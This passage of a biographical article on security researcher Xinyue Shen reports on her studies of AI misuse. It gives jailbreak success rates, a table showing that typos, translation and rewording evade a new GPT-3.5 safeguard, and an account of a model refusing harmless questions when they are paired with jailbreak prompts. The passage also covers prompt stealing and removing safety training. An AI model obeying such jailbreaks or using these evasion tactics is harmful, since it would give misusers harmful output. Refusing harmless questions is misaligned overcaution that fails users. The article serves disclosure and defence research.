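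Missed AI text matters more on Medium, where the true share would be 45% if the detector caught 80% of AI text instead of 98%. The detector was at least 92.5% accurate on text from nine models that were not covered in its training. But people who want to hide their use of AI can put the text through a tool that disguises it, and GPTracker had found that such tools were popular.

The biggest difficulty in interpreting the results is defining AI text. Sun and colleagues trained the detector partly on human posts that they had asked an LLM to polish, so an article whose English ChatGPT tidied up may count the same as one it wrote entirely from a title. The 37% is better understood as the share of Medium articles that an LLM wrote or substantially edited.

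On Medium, AI text was most common in technology articles and among authors with few followers. Authors with 1,000 or fewer followers had an average AI text rate of 54%. Posts that the detector classified as human-written received more likes and comments, but this may have little to do with how readers feel about AI, because authors with few followers would get fewer likes anyway.

### Prompt stealing

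Shen had earlier studied prompt theft. People sell prompts for image generators online, showing buyers a sample image. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, asked whether someone could recover the prompt from the image alone. They used 61,467 pairs of prompts and images to train one model to describe an image's subject and another to identify its style keywords. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their attack scored 0.43 on keywords, while the better existing tool scored 0.01. The resulting images were only slightly closer to the originals, at 0.80 compared with 0.77. The team also proposed a defence, PromptShield, which makes small calculated changes to an image to mislead the attacker's models. It worked in tests, but it relied on strong assumptions about what the defender knows, and attackers who adapted to it could weaken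 it.

The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2024. PromptBase, the best-known marketplace, responded to the researchers' warning with a tool for watermarking sample images. This may not be enough, since *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a newer attack that withstood text watermarks and random noise. Shen was also second author of a 2025 follow-up on stealing prompts found in the wild. Researchr's *sp 2025* lists it alongside GPTracker in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

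### Papers from 2026

Shen co-wrote two papers for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell from the outside whether an LLM service looks up documents before it answers, which providers do not always disclose.

Shen was fourth of nine authors on *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, about removing a model's safety training and restoring it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of fine-tuning, or further training, on four models. ORPO was the best at making models unsafe, and DPO was the best at restoring their safety, but DPO also made the models less useful. People who download a model that a stranger has modified may therefore lose some of its abilities when they make it safe again.

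CISPA also lists three papers by Shen at the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, held in The Hague in November, but gives no titles. They may include some of the preprints she co-wrote that year. In one preprint, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM had memorised particular training data by turning it into multiple-choice questions. Shen was also one of three lead authors of *"Humans welcome to observe"* (2026), a first study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

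*HarmfulSkillBench*, an April 2026 preprint by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, is the closest to Shen's work on custom GPTs. She is the fourth of its five authors. It studies "skills", reusable add-ons that people publish for AI agents. The team found that a small percentage of public skills are suited to harmful uses such as fraud or cyberattacks, and that models refuse harmful requests much less often when an agent has such a skill.

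## Public views, recognition and present role

Shen set out her view of the field in a talk, *Securing AI Systems Against Real-World Misuse*. IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, hosted it on 15 January 2026. She gave it online for the University of Waterloo in Canada on 26 February and at Aarhus University in Denmark on 7 April, with the same abstract each time.

In the abstract, Shen argues that misuse of systems like ChatGPT has grown alongside their abilities. She says researchers still have no systematic understanding of how people misuse these systems in practice, or of why defences keep failing, and that this results in "incomplete or misaligned safeguards" that leave individuals and society vulnerable. By "misaligned", Shen seems to mean that a safeguard is aimed at the wrong problem. AI researchers usually use the word for a model whose goals differ from those its makers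 intended.

Her agenda is to understand how users misuse AI systems, to detect and reduce misuse proactively, and to identify new security risks in the wider AI ecosystem. She doesn't sort her papers by these three aims, but most of them fit. "Do Anything Now" belongs to the first. GPTracker fits the first two, as it measured misuse and led OpenAI to remove chatbots. *UnsafeBench*, a 2025 paper on image safety classifiers that CISPA lists among her publications, fits the second. The third would include the work on add-ons for AI agents and a technical report on jailbreaking GPT-4o by voice. Zhang announced that report in May 2024, the month OpenAI released the model.

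Shen gives no figures in the abstract for the growth of misuse, and her studies can't supply them. "Do Anything Now" covers 13 months and GPTracker covers eight, and both mainly count what people publish, which may not reflect how often others use it.

Her work better supports the claim about defences. In "Do Anything Now", Shen and colleagues suggested that external filters did poorly because they are classifiers, limited by their training data. In one case, they asked ChatGPT for examples of hate speech against ethnic groups, and it suggested that the user create some. That advice is harmful but contains no explicit hate speech for a filter to recognise. The researchers left a full analysis of the causes for later, and Shen said in 2026 that the question was still open.

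They also concluded that no single measure can stop every jailbreak, and that a combination might work better.

The talk was about misuse by people. In the abstract, Shen takes no position on whether AI systems might become dangerous on their own.

### The case for publishing jailbreak prompts

To study misuse at scale, researchers have to collect material that misusers could also use. Shen and her co-authors released their 1,405 jailbreak prompts with their code, and planned to update the collection twice a year. They acknowledged in their paper that showing how a model produces harmful content could lead to misuse, but they considered it more important to raise awareness so that companies and researchers could develop stronger safeguards.

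They also practised responsible disclosure, which means telling companies about weaknesses so that they can fix them. They informed OpenAI, FlowGPT and the makers of three other models they had tested: ZhipuAI (ChatGLM), Databricks (Dolly) and LMSYS (Vicuna). Only LMSYS had acknowledged the findings when the paper was submitted, although they write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. The list does not include Google, whose PaLM 2 was one of the six models tested.

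Disclosure works less well for jailbreak prompts than for some of the other problems Shen has studied. When her team reported misused custom GPTs in 2024, OpenAI could delete them. It can't delete a jailbreak prompt that people have copied to other sites, so it has to retrain the model or add a filter, and users can then look for a way around the change.

The main objection to publishing a collection of jailbreak prompts is that it saves misusers work, and some of the best evidence for this is in the paper itself. Sixteen of the less popular prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, and the researchers note that finding such prompts among the many online takes time and work. Anyone who downloads the collection can skip much of that search, though they would still have to test the prompts.

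Half of those 16 prompts came from Discord, as did a third of the whole collection. People need an invitation to join a Discord server, and some users had asked for their prompts to stay there. Shen and colleagues describe their data as publicly available, which is partly why their ethics board did not class the study as research on human subjects. That description is defensible because they found the servers through a public directory. But publishing the prompts gave them a much larger audience than their writers had wanted, and people who would never have found the servers could read the strongest ones.

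The other prompts were already on public sites, so publishing them again probably added little risk. Someone who wanted a jailbreak prompt in early 2023 could go to JailbreakChat, where visitors voted on which ones worked.

A large collection is also more useful to defenders than to most misusers, because a misuser needs only one prompt that works, while a company has to block as many as it can, including obscure ones. Defenders can use the ordinary prompts in the collection too. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to harmless ones that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter trained only on jailbreaks might therefore block a lot of innocent role-play, and its developers need harmless examples to check for this.

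At least one person has used the data for defence. For a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, g25ait2149, a user of the model and data sharing site Hugging Face, built *rjd-v2-jailbreak-detector*, a filter that checks prompts before they reach a model. The developer lists the team's dataset on the detector's page and calls the detector an answer to "Do Anything Now". The developer also reports that it stays accurate when attackers disguise their text, for example with lookalike letters. Hugging Face has recorded more than 7,000 downloads of the dataset, but the count doesn't show how people used it.

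It is harder to tell whether publication made the big commercial models safer. The 55 main prompts had an average success rate of 0.685 on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. The first version of the paper appeared in August, so it may have contributed to the later drop. But OpenAI could have gathered the same prompts from Reddit itself, and it had not acknowledged the team's report.

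The November version failed users by refusing even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers combined them with the blocked prompts. It was apparently reacting to the jailbreak prompt and not to the request. OpenAI had probably built the safeguard from examples of known prompts, which supports the idea that collecting such prompts helps defenders, whoever collects them.

The safeguard also missed some. Three prompts from the smaller groups still had success rates above 0.8 on the November version, and rewording helped others get through:

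| Change to the prompts | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Reworded by an LLM (better of two instructions) | 0.376 | 0.714 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

By publishing these results, the team told misusers how to evade a then-new safeguard. However, typos and machine translation are obvious tactics, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten attempts. OpenAI probably learned more from the table than misusers did, because the table showed that the safeguard depended heavily on wording.

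Researchers can publish some of their data on jailbreaks and restrict the rest. 0DIN, a programme through which researchers report weaknesses in AI models, divides its data in this way. As Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, 0DIN's general data include details such as the type of weakness, the model affected and a summary of the risk. The prompts that trigger the weakness are in a separate, vetted subset. A research team could publish the same kind of general data and give the prompts only to people it has checked. The drawback is that other researchers can't reproduce a jailbreak study without its prompts, and independent researchers and students might struggle to get access.

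Shen and her co-authors were probably right to release the prompts from Reddit and public websites. The case is weaker for the Discord prompts, which they could have shared on request. Companies patch widely shared prompts, so a collection that ends in December 2023 is now of limited use to attackers. Regular updates would make it more useful to defenders but would also give attackers prompts that still work. Sharing each new batch with companies a few months before its release would reduce that risk.

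### Awards

In September 2024, Shen was one of the young researchers chosen to attend the 11th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, according to Zhang. At this annual meeting in Germany, students and early-career researchers meet winners of top prizes in mathematics and computer science, such as the Fields Medal and the Turing Award. Shen also received an Abbe Grant from the Carl Zeiss Foundation, a German funder of science. Zhang announced her selection and the grant together, so the grant probably supported her attendance.

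In January 2025, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia named her a Rising Star in AI, a title for early-career researchers it invites to present their work at a symposium.

Her Waterloo biography also lists her as a 2025 Machine Learning and Systems Rising Star. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, runs this programme for junior researchers who work on machine learning and the computer systems behind it. MLCommons (2025) chose 38 people from more than 150 applicants. They presented their research at a two-day workshop at Meta's headquarters in California that May.

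The same biography mentions the Best Machine Learning and Security Paper in Cybersecurity Award. The journal *Cybersecurity* gives this prize, one of four, for work published elsewhere. Each winning paper receives $1,500, according to SpringerOpen's *Cybersecurity Best Paper 2025*. *DecodingTrust*, a broad assessment of how trustworthy GPT models are, was the previous winner in the machine learning category. Another of the 2025 prizes went to a study of how to spend the same money twice on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, according to PolyU's *Best Practical Paper in Cybersecurity Award 2025*.

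CISPA announced on 21 July 2025 that one of its teams had won the machine learning prize, without naming the paper or its authors. Only papers published in 2024 were eligible. These include "Do Anything Now", Shen's study of prompt stealing, and other papers she co-wrote that year.

### Present role

On 25 November 2026, CISPA still listed Shen as a doctoral student in Saarbrücken, a little over four years after she began her doctorate. IMDEA Software had described her in January as a final-year student. Such listings are often out of date, so she may have defended her thesis or accepted a new position by then. Final-year students looking for an academic post often give talks like the three she gave in early 2026, though none of the hosts announced hers as a job talk.
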